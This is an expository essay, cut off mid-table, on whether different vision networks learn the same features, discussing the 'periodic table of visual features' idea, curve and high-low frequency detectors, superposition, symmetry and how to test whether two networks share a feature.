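# Whether different vision networks learn the same features: the idea of a periodic table of visual features

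## Background: features in vision networks and the 2020 proposal

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes an image as input and computes something about it, usually what the image shows. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the steps of this computation by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the outputs are correct. Researchers therefore have to examine the trained network to find out how it produces those outputs. They report finding neurons that respond to recognizable features, such as edges, curves, fur and dogs' heads.

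*Universality* is the claim that analogous parts form in different networks. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, made it the third of three claims about neural networks and added that in its strongest form it would allow a kind of "periodic table of visual features". The claim is difficult to test because training the same network twice from different random starting weights produces different final weights, and the twelfth neuron of a layer in one has no reason to correspond to the twelfth neuron in the other. Any comparison therefore needs a definition of what counts as the same feature.

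### From pixels to activations

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer of a *convolutional* network holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network applies every filter at every position of the image: it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Each filter thus yields a new grid of numbers, high wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. The second layer does the same thing with these grids in place of the three colors, and so on upward. In symbols, the value that filter $k$ produces at position $(x,y)$ is

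$$a_k(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_c \sum_{i,j} w_{k,c}(i,j)\, a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where $a_c$ is grid number $c$ of the layer below, $w_{k,c}$ holds the weights that link it to filter $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The values $a_k$ are *activations*, and a *neuron* (also unit, or channel) is one such filter applied at all positions. A neuron fires when its activation is above zero.

Most of the early work on features concerns one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, 2019). ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and the challenge was to sort them into 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons. Distill, the online journal that hosted the Circuits thread to which *Zoom In*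 belongs, called this a large number that a group effort could still tackle. The network's layers have names such as mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a, in order from the input. Each layer combines the outputs of the one before and covers a wider patch of the image, so the patterns grow more elaborate with depth, from edges to textures and then to larger patterns and parts of objects (Google Research, *Feature Visualization*, 2017).

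### Features and directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents. In the simplest case, one neuron's activity tracks the property, so a researcher can label the neuron with a description instead of an index number.

Ten neurons in layer mixed3b are the standard example. They respond to curved lines and curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found that each neuron prefers curves of one orientation and fires less as the curve rotates away from it, while brightness, texture and color make little difference. As one neuron stops firing, the next starts, and together they span the orientations. A group of neurons that detect different versions of the same thing is called a *feature family*. These curve detectors developed even though the network was trained only to name categories, a task many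 levels of abstraction away from curves.

Researchers can find out what a neuron responds to by collecting the photographs that activate it most. They can also use *feature visualization*, which *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes in detail. This method starts from an image of random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that activation, and repeats. For a curve detector, the noise turns into curves. Without constraints, the method produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph, so researchers add constraints, such as requiring the image to still activate the neuron after a slight shift or rotation.

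Deciding whether a neuron detects a particular feature can take judgment. Cammarata and colleagues describe a neuron one layer further on, in mixed4a, that resembles an upward-facing curve detector but has some puzzling extra behavior. It responds to photographs of the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, and they concluded that it is better described as a tilted-circle detector. Anyone counting curve detectors in two networks has to make similar decisions in both.

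A feature need not sit on a single neuron. If a layer has $n$ neurons, its activations at one position form a list of $n$ numbers, and a *direction* is a weighted combination of them:

$$f = v_1 a_1 + v_2 a_2 + \dots + v_n a_n$$

A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics and got a direction whose visualization is a black-and-white mosaic. Many random directions also seemed meaningful, though less often than single neurons did. This is why later work mostly starts with neurons and turns to other directions when neurons don't seem meaningful.

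### Circuits

A *circuit* is a set of connected features and the weights the network uses to compute some of them from others. An active neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Curve detectors, for instance, take their input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers.

A neuron deeper in InceptionV1 fires for dog heads whichever way they face, and Olah and colleagues traced how the network computes this. Over three layers, the network maintains two mirrored chains of neurons, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The chains inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them, and both chains excite the neurons at the end. Along the way, a head excites the neurons for a head with a neck only if it is on the side where the head should be.

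This somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have used a much cruder method, responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Two networks might both contain a neuron that fires for dog heads in any pose, one using mirrored chains and the other using the cruder method. They would then share a feature but not a circuit, so universality is a stronger claim about circuits than about features.

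### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several different things. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its feature visualizations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, rather than a subtle common property such as shininess or roundness. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to understand. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

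Olah and colleagues based their explanation on how the network represents cars. Layer mixed4c contains a neuron that, as far as they could tell, detects only cars. It responds to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, chiefly dogs, instead of using another pure car neuron as one would expect. They named this *superposition*, meaning that the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons.

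A network can use the same neurons for cars and dogs because the two seldom appear in the same place. When the shared neurons are active in the combination that stands for a car, later layers can detect the car with little risk of confusion. A layer of $n$ neurons has at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, so the layer can represent more features than it has neurons. Reading one feature then picks up slight interference from the others, which does little harm as long as few of them are active at once.

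This seriously complicates comparisons between networks. One network may represent cars with a single neuron while another spreads them over twenty, so someone who searches only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the second network lacks the feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) notes that polysemantic neurons were also an obstacle for the original study of InceptionV1. It then studies the same network with a sparse autoencoder, a newer tool meant to separate superposed features.

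### The networks under comparison

Several other designs recur in this literature. AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and led to the wide adoption of deep networks for vision. It has five convolutional layers, the first with large filters. VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman published in 2014, is a plain stack of small filters, and VGG19 has 19 layers of weights. The Inception networks, by Szegedy and colleagues, apply filters of several sizes in parallel within a layer and join the results. InceptionV3 and InceptionV4 are later, deeper versions. ResNet, which He and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes very deep networks trainable. ResNetV2-50 is a revised version with 50 layers.

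All of these are convolutional. A *vision transformer*, a design introduced in 2020, cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Its layers then update each patch's list using a weighted mixture of information from the other patches, near or far. A neuron in such a network is one coordinate of these lists.

Networks also differ in what they learn from. The classic ones learned from category labels that people had assigned to photographs, and training rewarded the right label. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captions. It has an image network and a text network, and training pushes the output for an image toward the output for its own caption and away from the outputs for other captions. DINO, from Facebook's AI researchers in the same year, uses neither labels nor captions. Two copies of the network each receive a different cropped or altered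 version of an image, and training makes the first copy's output match the second's. Researchers have trained both convolutional networks and vision transformers with each of these methods, so they can vary the network's design and what it learns from separately.

### The third claim of *Zoom In*

The first two claims of *Zoom In* are that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect them into circuits, both of which can be studied rigorously. The third is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They compared them to the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They argued that a strong version of an idea is worth stating even at the risk of being wrong.

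Their argument for the third claim starts with Gabor filters, which detect edges at particular angles. Few researchers dispute that these filters appear in the first layer of one network after another trained on natural photographs. Olah and colleagues reasoned that if later layers also have meaningful features, it would not be surprising for those features to recur and connect in the same ways. Others had already found neurons in different networks whose activity was highly correlated. Olah and colleagues considered this suggestive but not decisive, since two different features can be correlated because they tend to occur together.

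Their own evidence was a figure showing two feature families, curve detectors and *high-low frequency detectors*, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The text also mentions InceptionV3, models trained on Places365 (photographs sorted by type of scene, whereas ImageNet's are sorted mostly by object), and plain convolutional networks that the team trained from scratch on ImageNet.

One would expect a vision system to detect curves, and neuroscientists had already found neurons that do so in animals, but high-low frequency detectors were a new discovery. Frequency here means how quickly brightness changes from point to point, so it is high in feathers or wire mesh and low in a smooth wall or a blurred background. The detector fires when one side of its window has fine detail and the other is smooth. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the same thread, counts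 fifteen of them in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1, each tuned to its own range of orientations and together covering the full circle.

In hindsight, these detectors are clearly useful for finding the outlines of objects. When a camera focuses on a hummingbird, the garden behind it is blurred, so the boundary between the detailed and smooth areas is often the bird's outline. An edge detector can miss that outline if the bird and garden are equally bright. The detectors also fire at some boundaries within a single object, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen. The next layer, mixed3b, combines their output with other cues. Of the twenty neurons in that layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries, and they mostly respond the same way regardless of which side is detailed.

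The 2021 article also shows high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Each detector is a single neuron, rather than a combination of neurons fitted to imitate the detectors in InceptionV1. This supports the claim, because a combination with enough free weights can be made to resemble many things. The detectors also sit at similar depths, between 29 and 33 percent of the way through each network. In a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, the article reports only "candidate" detectors, for three orientations.

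Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature in animals after it was first noticed in artificial networks would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and that some neuroscientists had suggested the high-low frequency detector as a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since reported a possible example in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They found neurons in mice whose field of view has two parts: one responds to a fine texture wherever it falls within that part, and the other responds to a fixed coarse pattern. These neurons closely resemble high-low frequency detectors, but differ in responding to one particular coarse pattern.

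Olah and colleagues called the 2020 evidence anecdotal and said that they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks to give confident answers. The team knew both families well from InceptionV1 and then recognized them in other networks. That method can show that a feature recurs, but not what share of a network's features do, because nobody had gone through the neurons of VGG19 and counted those without a counterpart. Both families also come from early layers. The figure includes no dog heads or other features from deep in a network, and Olah and colleagues left open whether the recurrence of a few low-level features was "the exception or the rule". Every network in the figure was a convolutional classifier trained on labels, and vision transformers, CLIP and DINO did not exist yet.

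One detail in *Curve Detectors* is more persuasive to my mind than the figure's curves.

 

Curve detectors in many models, including ones trained on Places365, are also excited by small lines that stick out at right angles from the curve. Cammarata and colleagues call this effect combing and list several possible explanations without favoring any. Because nobody thought to look for combing, it is harder to attribute to the researchers' expectations than the shared response to curves, but Cammarata and colleagues again give no counts.

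Cammarata and colleagues planned three publications on curve detectors, covering the neurons' behavior, their circuits and how they compare between models. Distill's list of the thread's articles includes the first two but not the comparison. Later systematic comparisons include *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which covers 162 models.

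## What a periodic table of features would claim

The phrase "periodic table" appears near the end of *Zoom In*, in a passage about how researchers should spend their time. Olah and colleagues thought that the study of circuits could survive without universality, but that how far universality holds would determine what kind of research makes sense. If it held in full, researchers could study one model after another and enter what they found in a single "periodic table of visual features." If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. It might also hold in part, so that some lessons transfer from one model to the next and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

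A single catalogue of features would mostly save labor. Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and the examples in *Zoom In* come from InceptionV1, which was already six years old. With a catalogue, that work would apply to every later network, and researchers could look up the known features first and closely study only what was left. Without one, the work would have taught the team little beyond InceptionV1. They compared this to a world in which every animal species had a completely unrelated anatomy, and doubted that anyone there would study more than humans and a couple of domestic animals. If only some findings transfer, researchers also have to find out which ones, because a new network may not detect dog heads the way InceptionV1 does.

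In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) reprinted the passage and judged that universality will probably hold to at least some extent. Each universal feature would then give researchers "a stable foothold in the future models we study." This is a much more modest hope than a periodic table, since a few universal features would be useful even if most features were specific to one network.

### How widely features recur, and how many of them

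The narrowest claim is that networks learn the same features when they differ only in their random starting weights. If even these networks learn different features, a catalogue that covers many architectures is unlikely to work. Wider claims let the architecture, the training images or the objective vary, and the widest includes brains. The wider claims can't all be ranked in a single order, because two networks of different design trained on the same photographs may well have more in common than two networks of the same design, one trained on photographs and the other on X-rays. A report that features recur is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what varied between the networks.

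Some of InceptionV1's features probably depend on its training images. Its layer mixed3b has neurons that respond to fur parting in a particular direction, like hair on a head. Olah's team suspected that these neurons exist because ImageNet contains many dogs. A catalogue of features could list them as standard for networks trained on ImageNet, but probably not for all vision networks.

How many features recur is a separate matter. Write $F(N)$ for the set of features in network $N$, and assume for the moment that researchers agree on when two features count as the same. Three different claims then go by the name of universality:

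$$\bigcap_N F(N) \neq \varnothing \qquad\quad \frac{|F(N)\cap F(M)|}{|F(N)|} \approx 1 \qquad\quad \bigcup_N F(N)\ \text{stops growing}$$

The idea of a periodic table of visual features could involve three claims: some features occur in every network, any two networks have most of their features in common, and the list of features is closed, so researchers stop finding new ones after examining enough networks.

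The overlap between networks doesn't determine whether the list of features is closed. Suppose that every network has 100 features, 90 common to all networks and 10 unique to it. Any two networks overlap by 90 percent, but a list covering a thousand networks has 10,090 entries, 10,000 of which occur in only one network. If each network instead draws its 100 features at random from a fixed list of 1,000, two networks share only about ten features, and almost certainly no feature occurs in all thousand networks, but the list never grows beyond 1,000 entries.

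The chemical periodic table is a closed list of the elements that substances can contain, though a substance need not contain them all. Taken literally, the metaphor therefore allows for a network without curve detectors, but it would be weakened if researchers kept finding features that had no place in the table. *Zoom In* reports two families of features that appear in several networks. This evidence is relevant to whether some features recur but hardly at all to whether the list is closed.

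Networks trained on mathematics provide an example of a closed list with little overlap, which *Zoom In* does not. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for instance to find the single reshuffling of five objects that has the same effect as two reshufflings in a row. The experiments covered seven groups, with four seeds for each. All the networks used one general algorithm, which can work with any of several *representations* of the group (ways of writing its elements as matrices), but different networks learned different representations. The paper calls this weak universality, because the features all come from one family, and counts it as evidence against strong universality, because the specific features and circuits differ. Mathematicians can list the basic representations of a finite group in advance,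 but nobody can do the same for photographs, so the list for vision would have to come from examining networks.

Real features may not divide neatly into shared and unshared ones either. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* breaks each model's pattern of similarities between images into 50 dimensions and scores each dimension by how consistently it recurs in the other models. The scores range from 0.0003 to 0.54, compared with a median of 0.84 for reruns on the same model. These dimensions are not directions in a layer, so the scores do not apply directly to features. Still, 80 percent of the models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of the scores and at least one in the bottom quarter, which suggests that it is more useful to ask which parts of a network are universal than whether the whole network is.

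### What turns a list into a table

In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and found that similar chemical properties recurred at intervals. Where no known element fitted the pattern, he left a gap and predicted the missing element's properties from those of its neighbors. He could not have done this with an alphabetical list of the same elements, even though it would have been just as accurate. Chemists discovered gallium, scandium and germanium within the next two decades, and all three fitted his predictions. Physicists later replaced weight with the number of protons in the nucleus and explained the recurring properties by the arrangement of electrons.

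Order also matters because large networks may contain too many features for anyone to understand one at a time, as Olah points out in *Interpretability Dreams*. He hopes that the features have some organization, just as a database with a great many entries can still be understandable because it has a structure. Without such organization, even a complete and correct catalogue might be nearly useless.

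In 2020, Olah's team published the nearest thing to a first draft of such a table, sorting all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into groups. The first layer consists mostly of filters for edges at particular angles and for contrasts between colors. In the second layer, neurons detect edges regardless of their exact position or which side is dark. About a quarter of the neurons in the third layer detect lines, and others detect tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer, mixed3a, has high-low frequency detectors and neurons that detect curves, small circles and triangles. The fifth layer, mixed3b, has detectors for object boundaries, spirals and fur, and crude detectors for heads.

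The team placed each neuron by looking at its feature visualization, the photographs that activate it, the earlier neurons that feed into it and the later neurons that use it. They studied some neurons for months and many others for a few minutes. They called the groups ad hoc and suspected that some were real and others merely convenient. Quite a few neurons in mixed3b didn't fit neatly into any group, such as those that seemed to be a step toward detecting an animal's body parts but still responded to much else.

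The team compared their work to Mendeleev's. In a well-known story, he wrote the elements on cards and rearranged them as if playing solitaire. The team acknowledged that some historians doubt he used cards, but they took from the story that sorting things can be valuable before anyone has a theory to justify the arrangement. Biologists, for example, classified species long before they had a theory of evolution.

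That is a fair defense of sorting, but Mendeleev sorted elements that chemists had isolated from many different substances, and the team sorted the neurons of one network, InceptionV1. A classification based on one network includes that network's quirks along with whatever is general. Even in the first layer, InceptionV1's edge and color filters are messier than those of other networks, probably because it predates some techniques that improve training. The team noted that the same families seem to recur across models, and they closed by asking whether the families reflect real clusters or only a convenient taxonomy. They also asked whether there is a periodic table of *low-level* visual features, which is a much narrower idea than the one in *Zoom In*.

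### Symmetry as an ordering principle

Symmetry is the best candidate for an order within that classification. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) showed that many neurons in InceptionV1 are transformed copies of one another. Curve detectors are rotated copies. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with the small ones in early layers and the large ones in later layers. Other neurons detect the same arrangement in different hues. Some families vary in both hue and orientation, such as the neurons that respond to one color on one side and the opposite color on the other. Swapping the two colors in such a neuron is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees.

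The mathematical term for this is *equivariance*. If $f(x)$ lists the activations of a family for an image $x$, and $g$ is a transformation such as a rotation, then

$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

On the left, $g$ rotates the image, and on the right, it moves the original image's activations to other members of the family. So when a curve turns, the same activity appears in a different neuron. The weights have a matching symmetry. A curve detector gets positive weights from earlier curve detectors of the same orientation and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation, and this pattern rotates with the detector.

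This is enough to predict a missing entry. Suppose that a layer has curve detectors at 0, 45, 90, 135, 180, 225 and 315 degrees. If a researcher keeps turning a photograph of a curve by 45 degrees, each detector hands over to the next until the curve reaches 270 degrees, where no neuron takes over. The pattern calls for a detector there and specifies it in some detail:

- It should respond to the curve that the 225-degree detector prefers, turned by another 45 degrees.
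- It should get positive weights from earlier detectors at 270 degrees and negative weights from those at 90.
- Later circle detectors should use it, since a circle contains curves of every orientation.

If no neuron fits a place in the table, the network may have spread the detector over several neurons, another kind of neuron may serve the same function, or the network may have no such detector.

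Something close to this happened with InceptionV1. The ten curve neurons in layer mixed3b leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. *Curve Detectors* attributes the gaps partly to neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations and so help to cover them. Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reported directions in the layer that respond to several of the missing orientations. This is the clearest case in the vision literature of a gap that was later filled. It is a small success compared with gallium, because the new features are rotated versions of ten familiar ones and come from the same layer of the same network.

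In a bolder test, Olah and colleagues trained a different network, loosely modeled on InceptionV1, whose design forced half of its neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies and the other half to be unaffected by rotation. In the layer that corresponds to mixed3b, they found counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bulges and parting fur, which they counted as a successful and far from trivial prediction. The design guarantees the rotated copies, so the evidence is that the features being rotated were familiar ones, such as curves and fur. But the team trained the network on ImageNet, as InceptionV1 was, and picked out the counterparts by eye without reporting how many families had none.

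Judging by eye is also how the team found the families in the first place, and they describe it as slow work. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated it for mixed3b. The method starts from 32 versions of each image: sixteen rotations and their mirror images. It then trains a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a model that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Here the model sees only the activations for the original image and has to rebuild those for all 32 versions. Each dictionary entry $\mathbf{f}_i$ therefore consists of 32 blocks, one for each version, and rearranging the blocks amounts to rotating or flipping the feature. Gorton measured how similar two entries are by trying every rearrangement $g$ and keeping the best match:

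$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\ \cos\big(\mathbf{f}_i,\ g(\mathbf{f}_j)\big)$$

Here $\cos$ is 1 for two entries that point the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated, so two curve detectors score high whatever their orientations. A map that places similar entries close together shows clusters that largely match the hand-drawn groups, and it separates them more clearly than an ordinary sparse autoencoder does. This makes it less likely that the families are only a product of how people sorted them. The families are not always discrete, though, since one cluster changes gradually from angular corners to rounded bulges, and any boundary within it would be arbitrary.

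Symmetry has limits as an ordering principle even within InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found families with "holes" where a transformed copy is missing, so a feature that the pattern predicts may not exist. Rotated copies also become less common in the middle layers, where pairs of mirror images take their place, such as detectors for dog snouts that face left and right. Photos rarely show dogs upside down, so a detector for upside-down snouts would be of little use. The order therefore depends on the images as well as on the features. Networks also differ in how closely they follow a symmetry. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* reports that a network's accuracy on ImageNet correlates with how well it has learned the symmetry under shifts of the image.

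### Depth and composition

Symmetry arranges the members of a family but does not determine which families exist. In chemistry, the atomic number does that. Depth is the obvious counterpart in a vision network, but an imperfect one. High-low frequency detectors do sit about a third of the way through each network where researchers have found them, but one kind of feature can occupy several depths, as curve neurons do in four consecutive layers of InceptionV1. A layer number also means something different in a network with 50 layers than in one with eight.

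Composition, meaning the way a network builds a feature out of earlier ones, looks more promising than depth does.

InceptionV1 builds curves from short pieces of edge, and circles from curves. It also repeats a pattern of weights at a larger scale, which is the closest thing in these networks to the recurring properties of the elements. The pattern that combines small curves into a small circle in one layer combines large curves into a large circle two layers later.

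High-low frequency detectors are a good test of whether composition can predict anything. Nobody expected them, but a proper periodic table would have had an empty place for them. The network builds these detectors by putting a response to fine detail on one side and a response to smoothness on the other, and repeating the arrangement at different orientations. It builds detectors for the border between colored and black-and-white areas in the same way. In hindsight, a researcher who knew this recipe could have listed pairs of opposite properties and looked for a detector for each pair. The network also combines its color-border detectors into neurons that respond to one color in the center and the opposite color around it. By analogy, there should be neurons that respond to fine detail surrounded by smoothness, and anyone with a copy of the network can look for them.

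So far, though, this is an explanation after the fact. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has generally prioritized describing what networks have learned, and that much work remains on how and why such mechanisms form. Mendeleev had no explanation for his arrangement either, but he used it to make predictions that could have turned out wrong.

### Hard cases

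If researchers found curve detectors in 98 of 100 networks, a defender of the table could reply that the chemical periodic table is still valid even though many substances contain no gold, and that the glossary of *Zoom In* only requires a universal feature to form "reliably". A skeptic could answer that a useful table should let researchers predict the exceptions. If both exceptions were trained on images with hardly any curves, that would explain the absence, and the table's entry could list curves in the training images as a condition. But if they differed from the other 98 only in their random seed, researchers couldn't use the table to predict whether the next network would have curve detectors and would have to check.

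A periodic table of features can accommodate a list that grows with model size, just as chemists kept adding heavier elements that each took the next place in an existing order. This requires large networks to keep the features of small ones and add new ones that researchers could predict from the order, such as finer steps of orientation or further combinations of known parts. It would count against the idea if every larger network added its own assortment of features. Counting the neurons that networks share at different sizes is not enough to tell which is happening, because the number of shared neurons can rise while the number of unshared neurons rises faster.

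Features that split under closer study are a harder problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines features as units that cannot be disentangled into simpler factors, much as chemists once defined an element as a substance they could not break down. But a sparse autoencoder split one neuron in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. An autoencoder with a larger dictionary may divide these again. If the division never stops, the number of entries in the table reflects the size of the dictionary rather than the network.

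The best reply is that elements split too, since atoms of one element can differ in mass. Chemists kept them in one place in the table because they behave almost identically in reactions. Similarly, two directions could count as one feature if later layers use them in the same way, because the distinction then makes no difference to the network. Another reply is to make each entry a family of features, so that a network with eight curve detectors and a network with sixteen both have "curves", at different resolutions. But the first reply makes a feature's identity depend on the rest of its network, which complicates comparison with another network, and under the second, broad enough families would make almost any two networks look alike.

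### Whether differences are noise, and whether features are real kinds

In the most direct published criticism, *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) object to the view that all sufficiently capable systems converge on one best representation of the world. On that view, whatever two systems do not share is error or noise. They propose that representations depend on a system's *Umwelt*, a biologist's term for the part of the world that an organism can perceive and act on. For example, bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers that humans cannot see, and this difference is not noise. For an artificial network, the Umwelt consists of its architecture, training images and objective. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart detects different features than one trained to find tumors, but this does not make either network's model of the world worse.

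Bosch and colleagues argue against a stronger claim than any in *Zoom In*, which does not claim that there is a single best representation. They accept that some representations may be universal, but dispute how common and how important these are. A defender of the table could even adopt their position. If networks differ because their training images and objectives differ, the table could list those conditions, and the fur detectors of ImageNet networks would become a confirmed entry with a known cause. This works only if a few conditions cover many networks. If each new combination of images and objective needs its own list of features, researchers will still have to study models one by one. Bosch and colleagues also cite systematic differences between networks that differ only in random initialization, which no list of training conditions would explain.

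Features may be a convenient way of describing networks rather than something networks are made of. Philosophers would ask whether features are *natural kinds*, groupings that exist regardless of the interests of whoever does the grouping, as gold does and weeds do not. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it a working assumption of the field that features are the fundamental components of networks, and recommends making such assumptions explicit so that researchers can tell real obstacles from artifacts of the way they explain networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues explicitly offered their three claims both as statements about what networks are like and as advice on useful ways to understand them. A table could succeed as advice even if its entries were not natural kinds, provided that different researchers using it on the same network arrived at the same entries.

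Researchers might not currently mean the same thing by "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things they call features: single neurons, directions in a layer, entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, and components of a circuit. It attributes the ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. Two researchers could therefore compare the same pair of networks, one counting neurons and the other counting dictionary entries, and report very different amounts of overlap without either making a mistake.

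## What would show that two networks share a feature

Olah and colleagues did not accept correlated neurons as proof that two networks share a feature, because a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies would be highly correlated. Both fire on most photographs of dogs, but one responds to texture and the other to the animal's shape. If one network had only the fur detector and another only the dog detector, a catalogue that listed the two detectors as one feature would be wrong about at least one network.

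### Fur and dogs in numbers

Invented numbers show how misleading a correlation can be. Suppose that a researcher shows two networks the same 10,000 patches of photographs. The dog detector in one network fires on 500 of them, the fur detector in the other fires on 600, and 480 patches make both fire. For detectors that either fire or don't, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{p_{DF} - p_D\,p_F}{\sqrt{p_D(1-p_D)\,p_F(1-p_F)}} = \frac{0.048 - 0.05 \times 0.06}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.06 \times 0.94}} \approx 0.87$$

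where $p_D$ and $p_F$ are the shares of patches on which each detector fires and $p_{DF}$ is the share on which both do. A correlation of 1 would mean that they fire on exactly the same patches, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. The detectors disagree on only 140 patches, or 1.4 percent of the sample, and all the evidence that they are different features is in those patches.

Requiring a higher correlation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two networks both have dog detectors, but each detector misses a fifth of the 500 dogs at random. Each then fires on 400 patches and both fire on about 320, which gives a correlation of 0.79. A researcher who required at least 0.85 would accept the fur detector as a match for the dog detector but reject these two dog detectors as a match for each other.

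Choosing the images differently does help distinguish a dog detector from a fur detector. Suppose that of 1,000 patches, 250 show furry dogs, 250 show other furry things such as cats and rugs, and 500 show neither. If both detectors work perfectly, their correlation is only 0.58. If hairless dogs replace 250 of the patches that show neither, the correlation falls to zero. The detectors haven't changed, so the correlation between two neurons depends on the images as well as on the networks.

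### Four degrees of sameness

Two neurons can be the same in a weaker or a stronger sense, and each sense needs different evidence.

The weakest evidence that two networks share a feature is that a neuron in one and a neuron in the other respond alike to natural images. A computer can easily compare millions of pairs of neurons this way, so matching algorithms usually start there. But similar responses don't show whether the neurons detect the same thing or two things that tend to occur together.

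Two networks share a feature in a stronger sense if their candidate features also respond alike to images built to separate rival descriptions. For example, images of hairless dogs and furry rugs can distinguish a dog detector from a fur detector. This test rules out only the rival descriptions that the researcher thought of, and it doesn't show how each network computes the response.

Some of this can be automated. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, imagines one network that recognizes cats by their ears and another that recognizes them by their tails. His method takes a photograph of something else, such as a toucan, and adjusts its pixels until a layer of the network responds as it does to a photograph of a cat. For the network that uses tails, the method would give the toucan a cat's tail but not a cat's ears, since adding ears would not bring the activations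 closer. The network that uses ears would not respond to the altered image as a cat. Jones compared whole layers of nine architectures trained on ImageNet. Their average similarity was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on the altered ones. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), the paper on which his article is based, concludes that researchers significantly overestimate how similar networks are because features occur together in images.

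The toucan with a cat's tail is an idealized example. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows that the pixel changes that make an ordinary network respond to a photograph as if to a cat are nearly invisible to people. Recognizable parts of the cat appear only when the network has been trained to resist such changes. Two ordinary networks might therefore agree about every visible ear and tail and still get a low score because they react differently to tiny changes. Whether such disagreement counts against a shared feature depends on how "shared feature" is defined, and researchers should settle the definition before they see the score.

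Two neurons can also be built the same way, from corresponding earlier features with corresponding weights. Two dog-head detectors would not meet this standard if only one of them used mirrored chains for left-facing and right-facing heads. Showing that two neurons meet it requires first showing that their earlier features are the same, and so on down to the pixels. Meeting this standard does not show that later layers use the neurons' outputs in the same way.

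Finally, two neurons can have the same use, as when curve detectors in both networks feed into circle detectors. Neurons with similar uses can still respond to different things. For example, a fur detector and a dog detector might both help a later neuron recognize a terrier. Use also depends on the task. A network trained to classify scenes has no categories for dog breeds, so its fur detector cannot contribute to the same outputs as one in an ImageNet network.

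The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a rule that assigns one number to each image. Under this definition, two networks share a feature if their numbers agree on all relevant images, however they compute them. Responses to separating stimuli are then the most direct evidence for a shared feature, and only a shared circuit requires the same construction. Construction is still useful evidence about features because nobody can test every image, and the weights may reveal a second cause of firing that no test image triggered.

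### The seven tests for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 really detect curves, and they recommended the same tests for other features. The tests establish what a neuron in one network does, so researchers comparing two networks would have to run the tests on both.

| Test | What researchers do | Degree of sameness it supports |
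|---|---|---|
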